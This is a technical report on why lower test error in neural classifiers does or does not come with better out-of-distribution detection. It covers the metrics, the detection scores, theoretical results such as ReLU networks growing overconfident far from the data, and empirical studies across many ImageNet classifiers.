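# The trade-off between small in-distribution test error and good out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers

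## What do test error and out-of-distribution detection measure?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers usually judge it by its test error, the share of held-out inputs that it labels wrongly. These inputs are in-distribution (ID), meaning that they come from the same distribution as the training data. In use, the classifier may also receive out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution. In this report, OOD inputs are mostly ones that fit none of the training classes. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle may receive a picture of a bottle, a scanned page of handwriting or the static from a broken camera. It will still return one of its ten labels, often with high confidence. OOD detection is the task of recognising such inputs and setting them aside.

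Some ways of training a classifier lower its test error but weaken its out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and others improve detection but raise test error, which is why researchers speak of a trade-off. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), lists among the basic desirable properties of a detector that good performance on OOD inputs should not harm performance on in-distribution inputs. How far this is achievable depends on what test error and OOD detection measure, and on which of several claims "trade-off" refers to.

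### From an input to a decision

Take a classifier with $K$ classes. Its layers turn the input $x$ into a vector of features $h$, and a final linear layer turns the features into $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. The probabilities of the $K$ classes always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". Valdenegro-Toro's notes call this the closed-set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats every input as one or the other.

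A detector adds a second decision, whether to accept the input as ID. It computes an OOD score $S(x)$, accepts the input if $S(x)$ is at least some threshold $\lambda$, and rejects it otherwise. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, describe a deployed system that receives ID and OOD inputs in unknown proportions and must label the ID inputs accurately while rejecting the OOD ones. Engineers typically choose $\lambda$ from ID data alone, for example so that 95% of ID inputs pass, because they don't know in advance which OOD inputs the system will receive.

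### Test error, AUROC and FPR95

Test error depends only on which class the classifier ranks highest for each in-distribution input. Accuracy is one minus test error, and neither is computed using out-of-distribution inputs.

Measuring detection is less simple, because the result depends on the threshold and on how common OOD inputs are. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time and useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave this as their reason for adopting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it has a plain meaning. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than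 a random OOD input:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

with ties counting half. A detector that scores at random gets 50%, and one that ranks every ID input above every OOD input gets 100%.

A deployed system has to use one threshold, and FPR95 measures performance at a particular one. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a lower value is better.

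Suppose, for example, that the score is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. Four ID inputs have confidences 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the classifier mislabels only the last, so its test error is 25%. Four OOD inputs have confidences 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The ID input at 0.99 has higher confidence than all four OOD inputs, those at 0.95 and 0.90 have higher confidence than three each, and the one at 0.60 has higher confidence than two. So 12 of the 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD input are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 75%. If the OOD input at 0.97 fell to 0.65 and nothing else changed, 14 pairs would be correctly ordered and the AUROC would rise to 87.5%.

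| | Highest OOD confidence 0.97 | The same input at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 25% | 25% |
| AUROC | 75% | 87.5% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| ID inputs rejected when the detector catches every OOD input | 75% | 25% |

The test error cannot change, and FPR95 does not change either. With four ID inputs, accepting 95% of them means accepting all four, so the threshold is 0.60 and two OOD inputs pass in both cases. AUROC can therefore improve without changing how a system behaves at its chosen threshold.

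The table includes the last row because some publications call that quantity FPR95. *MorphSNN* (2026), for instance, defines FPR95 as the percentage of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, also counts OOD inputs as the positive class. AUROC is the same under both conventions if the sign of the score is also flipped, but FPR95 differs. In the example, the two versions of FPR95 are 50% and 75% for the same classifier and the same eight inputs.

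Test error and AUROC are defined independently, but the example suggests why people expect them to improve together. The classifier has low confidence on the ID input it mislabels, and that input accounts for two of the four badly ordered pairs. A classifier that makes fewer errors may have low confidence on fewer ID inputs, so fewer of them would fall below the OOD inputs.

### Five OOD scores

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, measured as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the standard baseline in 2016. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 4.96%, and MSP separated its test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the test error was 20.7% and the AUROC 91%. They also fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave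 the noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. MSP can therefore rank inputs usefully even when it is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right.

Four other scores recur in the research on accuracy and detection. In each formula here a higher value means a more ID-like input.

- MSP, $S = \max_k p_k$, is the probability of the predicted class.
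- The maximum logit, $S = \max_k z_k$, is the same quantity before the softmax, so it keeps the overall size of the logits.
- The energy score, $S = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for MSP, is a smooth version of the maximum logit that takes in all classes.
- The nearest-neighbour score of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, is $S = -\lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$, the negative distance from the input's features, scaled to length one, to the $k$-th closest training example.
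- The Mahalanobis score, $S = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$, is the negative distance from the features to the closest class mean $\mu_c$, measured in units of the spread $\Sigma$ that the classes share.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score, combining such distances from several layers and adding a small perturbation to the input. The one-layer formula above is the basic form, which fits one Gaussian distribution per class with a covariance shared by all classes, as *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) describes.

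The logarithm of MSP is the maximum logit minus the energy score, $\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Both terms tend to be larger for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, while the energy scores, as defined here, were 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of MSP on their CIFAR-10 network cut the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on images of textures.

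Later work has not settled on a best score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that which scores are competitive depends on the geometry of the features and on how far the OOD data lie from the training data. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 networks and found none that was best throughout. How well a classifier detects OOD data therefore depends on the score used with it.

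### Why a detector alone cannot cost accuracy

All five scores can serve as post-hoc detectors. A post-hoc detector takes an already trained classifier, computes a score from it and leaves its predictions unchanged. Sun and colleagues (2022) applied several to one CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer member of a standard family of image networks), and averaged the results over five OOD test sets:

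| Score | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.21% | 90.86% | 57.67% |
| Energy | 94.21% | 93.05% | 38.02% |
| Mahalanobis | 94.21% | 86.50% | 37.94% |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.21% | 94.55% | 29.15% |

The accuracy column is constant because all four methods use the same network. The values in the other columns vary widely, and the methods rank differently by AUROC than by FPR95. Mahalanobis has the worst AUROC of the four but the second-best FPR95. Its AUROC is 97.80% on house numbers and 69.56% on photographs of places, a difference that the average doesn't show.

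Some post-hoc detectors alter the input or the features to compute a score. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a small perturbation to each image before scoring it. If the detector accepts the image, the network classifies the unperturbed original, so its prediction doesn't change. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs makes the classifier less useful in practice, and some joint metrics count this, but test error covers every ID input whether or not the detector accepts it. OOD detection can therefore increase test error only through how engineers train or design the classifier.

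### Near-OOD, far-OOD and open-set recognition

AUROC also depends on which OOD inputs are tested. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble them at all. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD sets, since both show single objects of other kinds, such as bottles and apples. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Their far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, describes near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in what they depict, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in style or image statistics.

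ImageNet's 1,000 everyday categories make it hard to separate near-OOD from far-OOD data by content, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD test sets for ImageNet by how well detectors performed on them. The near-OOD group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far-OOD group contains iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping. Because the groups were chosen by detector performance, the finding that near-OOD data is harder on ImageNet is partly true by construction. In the 2023 benchmark, MSP scored 76.02% on ImageNet's near-OOD group and 85.23% on its far-OOD group. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on content, MSP scored slightly higher on near-OOD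 data (80.27%) than on far-OOD data (77.76%).

Researchers have since divided the test sets more finely. Krumpl and colleagues add "extreme" sets, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier, and synthetic sets that mimic faults like sensor failure. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure distance with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and sort the test sets into near, mid and far. Images of house numbers are mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for Tiny ImageNet, so whether a test set is near or far depends on the dataset the classifier was trained on.

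Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field with almost the same goal of labelling inputs from known classes and flagging inputs from unknown ones. The two fields differ mostly in how they test detectors. Open-set studies often split a single dataset, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown, while OOD studies take unknown inputs from other datasets. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) describes the two fields in terms of semantic shift, where new categories appear, and covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. For a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day, a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. Splitting one dataset isolates semantic shift, but using another dataset usually adds covariate shift too,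 so a detector may get a high far-OOD score partly by responding to a change of style.

Methods that do well at either OOD detection or open-set recognition tend to do well at both. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues found that the maximum logit beat MSP on OOD benchmarks (94.38% against 93.41% AUROC) and on open-set benchmarks (90.32% against 88.90%). Open-set results are therefore also evidence about accuracy and OOD detection, and are most similar to the near-OOD results.

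### Three claims under one word

Researchers who say that accuracy and detection trade off may be reporting a correlation across models. They collect many trained classifiers, plot AUROC against accuracy and look at the slope. The 56 networks of Krumpl and colleagues share one architecture and one training set, and among the more accurate of them, average AUROC declines slightly as accuracy rises. The slope could go the other way in another collection, because networks that differ in accuracy also differ in their losses, data augmentation and training schedules.

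An engineer deciding whether to adopt a new training method needs to know how one change to a model affects its test error and AUROC. The change might be a different loss, a wider network or outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give uniform probabilities on a set of OOD examples. The 2023 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that a change in training can improve detection with or without reducing accuracy. Training a CIFAR-100 network with G-ODIN, a variant of ODIN that learns part of its score, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 85.67%, compared with 77.76% for MSP on the ordinary network, but reduced accuracy from 77.25% to 74.46%. On CIFAR-10, training the network to recognise rotations of its images as a side task reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.68%, compared with 88.03% for MSP on the ordinary network. Accuracy was 95.35%, compared with 95.06% before, a difference within the variation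 between training runs.

The strongest claim would be that, for a given task, no classifier can have both a test error below one value and an AUROC above another. Examples of changes that improve detection but raise test error cannot establish this, since somebody may find a change that raises it less. A theorem in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points against a general limit of this kind. It describes the logits that minimise the expected loss when a classifier is trained to have high energy scores on ID data and low ones on a set of outliers. Those logits give the same class probabilities as an optimal ordinary classifier. Their energy score also increases linearly with the probability that the input is ID, so it ranks inputs in the best possible way for telling ID data from those outliers.

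One set of logits can be used both to classify an input and to detect whether it is OOD, because adding the same constant to all $K$ logits leaves every softmax probability unchanged but raises the energy score by that constant. The differences between logits can therefore encode the class, and their common level can encode how familiar the input is. However, the theorem assumes an ideal minimiser, and its guarantee covers only the kind of outliers used in training. A network with limited data and capacity may still have to give up some classification accuracy for better OOD detection, or the reverse, and other OOD inputs may resemble neither the training classes nor the training outliers.

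## Why can an accurate classifier be confident on inputs unlike its training data?

A classifier could use the common level of its logits to encode how familiar an input is, but ordinary training does not reward this. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Write $p(x)$ for the density of ID inputs, $p(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ given input $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ for the network's softmax probability. The average loss is then

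$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how ambiguous the labels are, and no network can reduce it. The divergence KL measures how far the network's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. Both terms are averages over ID inputs, so where $p(x)=0$, $q$ can take any values without changing the loss. The density $p(x)$ enters the loss only as a weight, and a network can reach the minimum without representing it.

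### Class probabilities and input density

Even exact knowledge of $p(y\mid x)$ would not be enough to detect OOD inputs. Suppose each input is a single number from one of two equally common classes. One class has a normal distribution around $-1$ and the other around $1$, both with standard deviation 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the class centered at $1$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At $x=0$, an ordinary input midway between the classes, the correct confidence is 50%. At $x=10$, nine standard deviations from the nearer class, the correct confidence is only about two parts in a billion below 100%. A perfect classifier with MSP as its score would therefore rank $x=10$ as more ID-like than $x=0$.

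The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best score for telling ID inputs from OOD inputs is the ratio of their densities, $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, which does not involve class labels. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, no other score flags more OOD inputs while wrongly flagging the same share of ID inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) broadly criticize OOD detection methods for this mismatch in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Low confidence means that a model is unsure which ID label applies, and a large feature distance means that the input's features are unusual. Neither is the same as coming from another distribution. For example, networks are less certain about ImageNet photographs that have more than one correct label, although these photographs are ID, and logit-based scores separated them from images of other categories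 with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were as certain about photographs of striped textures, which are OOD, as they were about ID images, and the scores did about as well as chance.

Learning $p(x)$ would not fully solve the problem, because the best score also depends on the OOD density. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID and OOD inputs drawn from normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Using the exact ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because very negative inputs get low scores even though they are almost certainly ID. Using $-x$ as the score gives 92.1%, the highest possible. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that the ID density is the best score when OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space in which the detector measures density, but an engineer rarely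 knows whether they are.

### A feature the classifier ignores

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give a small example of how good classification can hide a strange input. Each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which both have a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of $x_1$, except that noise occasionally flips it. The best classifier is $\operatorname{sign}(x_1)$, which ignores $x_2$. It therefore treats the input $(1, 1000)$ exactly like $(1, 0)$, although a value of 1000 for $x_2$ lies a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

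Suppose noise flips 1% of the labels, and the OOD inputs have the usual values of $x_1$ but always have $x_2=1000$. A network whose only feature is $x_1$ can reach a test error of 1%, the lowest possible. Every score computed from that feature, or from the logits, has the same distribution on ID and OOD inputs, so MSP, energy, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis all have an AUROC of 50%. If the network also has $x_2$ as a feature, with a weight of zero in the final layer, its predictions and test error stay the same, but the Mahalanobis score separates the two groups almost perfectly. The classification loss is equal for the two networks, so it does not favour the one that supports detection.

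The training data cannot determine whether a detector should flag $(1, 1000)$, because the answer depends on what the numbers mean. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that if they are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about such an abnormal value. If $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it.

Li and colleagues found the same effect in images. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. They also estimated the best detection possible with the features of ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even with the features of a very large network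 pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on images of other categories was more than 5 percentage points below 100%. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier on the same features might reduce it.

High accuracy does not rule out such failures. A language model in the same study was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but its uncertainty-based scores had an FPR95 of over 92% on inputs from a question-answering dataset.

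Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, turn the ignored feature into a theorem about classifiers trained on a single domain, such as medical images of one kind. They split each input into class features $x_y$ and domain features $x_d$. The domain features identify the kind of image, are statistically independent of the class features and don't help to tell the training classes apart. The theorem concerns a representation $z$ that keeps everything relevant to the label and minimises

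$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between compressing the input and predicting the label. Any such minimiser has $I(x_d;z)=0$, so it contains no trace of the domain. An X-ray classifier of this kind could tell diseases apart but would have discarded the fact that its inputs are X-rays.

Ordinary cross-entropy has no explicit compression term, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. In their experiments, which show a partial loss, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on images of colon tissue, leaving out a third of the classes, and measured FPR95 on those classes and on eight image sets from other domains.

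| OOD score | FPR95, held-out tissue classes | FPR95, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Nearest neighbour in the features of another, pretrained network | 67.4% | 0.0% |
| Pretrained network as a filter, then nearest neighbour | 41.5% | 0.2% |

With MSP, the detector accepted 96.1% of texture photographs as colon tissue. The Mahalanobis score did much better on the same network, so the network's features must still have contained a good deal of information about the domain, which MSP used poorly.

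The reverse problem affects networks trained without labels. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) argues that these networks discard whatever their objective does not need, which can include the features that separate classes. Its guarantee of failure applies only when the OOD data include everything that is not ID, and such networks can do well on the usual benchmarks. Compression towards any objective, including classification accuracy, can therefore discard features needed to detect some OOD inputs.

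### Far from the data, confidence approaches 100%

If a classifier ignores a feature, changing that feature can make an input stranger without changing the classifier's confidence. In many networks, confidence rises when an input moves far enough from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with the function $\max(0,t)$.

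The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network is an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). There are finitely many on–off patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, and in each region the logits are $z(x)=Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$.

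Now follow a ray from the origin through a point $x$, whose points are $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ growing. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never return to it. With only finitely many regions to pass through, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the gap between the logits of the leading class $k$ and another class $j$ is

$$z_k-z_j=\alpha\,(v_k-v_j)\cdot x+(a_k-a_j)$$

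where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. This gap grows linearly with $\alpha$. The confidence is

$$p_k=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{-(z_k-z_j)}}$$

so it tends to 1 as the gaps grow. Take two classes and a gap that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, starting from zero. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence 73.1%. At distance 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. At distance 20 it is 99.995%. Far enough out, an OOD input has higher confidence than any given ID input, so the AUROC of MSP on such inputs falls towards 0% rather than 50%.

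The theorem has mild conditions and covers networks with leaky ReLU units, convolutional layers, residual connections, and average or max pooling. It requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in the region where the ray ends up, since two classes' logits could then stay tied however far the input moves. It holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are rare directions in which the logits of two leading classes have exactly the same slope. Dividing all logits by a constant, as ODIN does, only increases the distance at which confidence becomes high. In the two-class example, dividing by 1,000 moves the point of 99.3% confidence from distance 10 to distance 10,000.

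The Mahalanobis score still rejects these inputs. The logits are a linear function of the features, so a logit gap can grow without limit only if the features do too, and their Mahalanobis distance from every class mean then also grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour score scales features to length one, which removes this growth. The energy score depends on whether the largest logit rises or falls along the ray, which the theorem does not determine.

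The theorem also requires an unbounded input space, whereas image pixels have values between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues went beyond this range by multiplying images of random noise by a growing constant. Half of the noise images reached 99.9% confidence by a factor of 1.5 for a handwritten-digit classifier and by 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of these inputs were no longer valid images. Training the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise raised its median factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect. When Hein and colleagues moved the scaled inputs back into the valid range, the ordinary networks still had over 95% confidence on nearly all of these unusual images, a result the theorem does not guarantee.

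A natural near-OOD image, such as a photograph of a bottle, lies in the same bounded space as the CIFAR-10 photographs, and there is no reason to think it lies in the outer region where the proof applies. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 85.6%. Features that the two datasets share explain its errors on CIFAR-100 better than distance does.

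The proof depends on the form of the network but not on its training. A ReLU network with random weights has near-chance test error, yet its confidence also approaches 1 far from the origin. Some other architectures can avoid this effect, including networks that compute their outputs from distances to stored points, so it is a property of the architecture rather than a result of high accuracy.

### What a detector can learn from ID data alone

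In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about any algorithm that learns OOD detection from ID data alone. They ask when such an algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. If all pairs are allowed, no algorithm can do this except in trivial cases. Allowing only pairs that don't overlap does not generally make it possible, even for models whose complexity is limited enough to make ordinary classification learnable.

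*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens this result. It shows that learning is still impossible over all pairs of distributions that do not overlap, even if any decision rule is allowed and the number of examples needed can differ from pair to pair. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every such pair, which is 25% when half the inputs are OOD. A finite set of examples fits infinitely many pairs, so a detector that allows for all of them has to reject most of the space between its examples, including places where new ID inputs will fall.

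Further assumptions make the problem solvable. If OOD inputs always lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from the ID region, a detector can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. This detector never accepts an OOD input, and it covers more of the ID region as training examples are added. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a fixed distance when either the ID or the OOD density is smooth. A smooth density cannot jump at the edge of its region, so little of its mass lies close to the other distribution. Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether near-OOD data can be detected in general.

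Neither set of impossibility results shows that OOD detection conflicts with accurate classification. Garov and Chaudhuri leave class labels out of their main analysis, so test error plays no part in it. Fang and colleagues' AUROC results depend only on where ID and OOD inputs lie. Their other results use an error measure that counts an ID input as wrong if the system mislabels or rejects it. When ID and OOD inputs overlap, accepting the shared region lets OOD inputs through, and rejecting it loses ID inputs. This trade-off concerns the acceptance threshold, which does not affect test error.

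### Does lower test error have to worsen detection?

None of these arguments shows that it does. They show that lower test error need not improve detection, and a result for known distributions shows that the lowest possible test error is compatible with the best possible detector. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, look for the system that makes the fewest mistakes on accepted ID inputs while accepting at least a set share of ID inputs and at most a set share of OOD inputs. One optimal solution always labels inputs with the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible test error. It then accepts those for which

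$$r(x)+\mu\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

is small, where $r(x)$ is the chance that the label is wrong and $\mu$ sets the weight of the density ratio. However strict the limit on OOD inputs, only the acceptance rule has to change. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same division of labour from the costs of the different mistakes.

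Yang and colleagues' theorem does not show that lower test error requires worse domain robustness, although they write that "better class-specific optimization necessarily leads to worse domain robustness". A representation that keeps the whole input keeps everything relevant to the label, so it allows the same minimum test error. It is the compression term that removes the domain features. Their remedy, a pretrained filter, cuts FPR95 on other domains to 0.2% without changing any of the classifier's labels.

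More in-distribution training data can worsen detectors that use epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters, to flag out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer, which keeps a distribution over its weights, to a three-class problem. As the training set grew, the uncertainty about the weights shrank and OOD detection deteriorated toward the level of an ordinary network with fixed weights. The added data removed the benefit of using epistemic uncertainty but did not make an ordinary detector worse.

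Limited capacity, however, can create a real trade-off. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, suppose that the network has room for only one feature, $h=x_1\cos\theta+x_2\sin\theta$. At $\theta=0$, its test error is as low as possible, but it cannot detect a change in $x_2$. Increasing $\theta$ to 0.01 radians adds about 0.3 percentage points to the test error and shifts $h$ by ten standard deviations when $x_2=1000$, which makes such inputs easy to detect. Detecting smaller anomalies requires a larger increase in test error. For example, shifting $h$ by three standard deviations when $x_2=10$ adds about 9.5 percentage points. With room for a second feature, the network could detect both anomalies without any increase in test error.

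## Do more accurate classifiers detect out-of-distribution inputs better?

Classifiers with lower test error may detect OOD inputs better in practice, although lowering test error does not necessarily improve detection. Researchers have tested this by comparing accuracy with OOD-detection AUROC across many trained classifiers. Several studies between 2021 and 2025 found that more accurate classifiers usually detect OOD inputs better. In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training data fixed, varied only the training recipe, and found almost no overall relation between accuracy and OOD detection.

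### Evidence that accuracy helps

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones. They trained a small convolutional network in three ways on the standard open-set benchmarks, which include handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The Pearson correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 means that all points lie on a rising straight line.

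Part of that figure reflects differences between datasets. Digits are easy to tell apart, and unknown digits are easy to tell from known ones, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. Earlier work reported that MSP had an AUROC of 97.8% on the digits and 57.7% on Tiny ImageNet. A plot that combines such datasets can slope upwards even if accuracy makes no difference to detection within any of them.

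ImageNet allows a fairer comparison, because all the classifiers learn the same 1,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues tested several families of architectures on two sets of 1,000 other categories, a "hard" set close in meaning to the training classes and an "easy" set further away. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, it was 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy one. Deeper ResNets were better at both classification and detection, so depth could explain the correlation within that family.

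Vaze and colleagues also changed the training. With longer training, stronger data augmentation and softened labels, the AUROC of MSP rose from 57.7% in earlier work to 82.7% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10. This is evidence of the effect of a change, not only of a correlation. However, they made several changes at once, and the original network was poorly trained.

To explain the correlation, Vaze and colleagues turned to calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among the ID inputs on which it has confidence $p$, it labels a share $p$ correctly:

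$$P\big(\hat y = y \mid \max_k p_k = p\big) = p$$

With unlimited data, a classifier that minimises cross-entropy outputs the true class probabilities and is therefore perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that classifiers with lower test error are closer to this minimum and so better calibrated. A calibrated classifier has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong, and any label it gives an input from an unknown class is wrong. A more accurate classifier should therefore be less confident on such inputs.

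The last step is weak because calibration, like the training loss, concerns only ID inputs. A perfectly calibrated classifier can have any confidence on OOD inputs. Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of ID inputs and has 90% confidence in every prediction. It is perfectly calibrated, but MSP gives all inputs the same score, so the AUROC is 50%.

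With some training recipes, lower test error does not bring better calibration either. In the collection of Krumpl and colleagues, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.62% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.19% accuracy and 41.27% for the most accurate network, at 80.92%. Across the collection, calibration error correlated only weakly with AUROC (−0.17).

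### Hundreds of ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested how well 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers detect unknown classes using MSP. They took the unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and removed any that overlapped with the known ones.

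They then built a separate test for each classifier. They sorted the unknown classes by the classifier's average confidence on each and picked 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for that classifier to the hardest. On the hardest group, detection was close to chance. Most classes were easy for some classifiers and hard for others, but a few were hard for nearly all of them. For example, every classifier labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that viceroys closely resemble.

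Accuracy predicted detection better than any other property that Galil and colleagues measured. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the classifiers, was 0.65 between accuracy and average AUROC, and between 0.6 and 0.73 on each of the nine easier groups. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it was only 0.34 to 0.43.

Some of that drop is expected, since a correlation usually shrinks when the range of one variable narrows. But in the same group, another measure became more informative: the AUROC with which confidence separates a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes on ID data. Its correlation with OOD detection was 0.4 to 0.5 among all the classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate fifth. So for strong classifiers, whether mistakes have low confidence matters more for OOD detection than how many mistakes there are.

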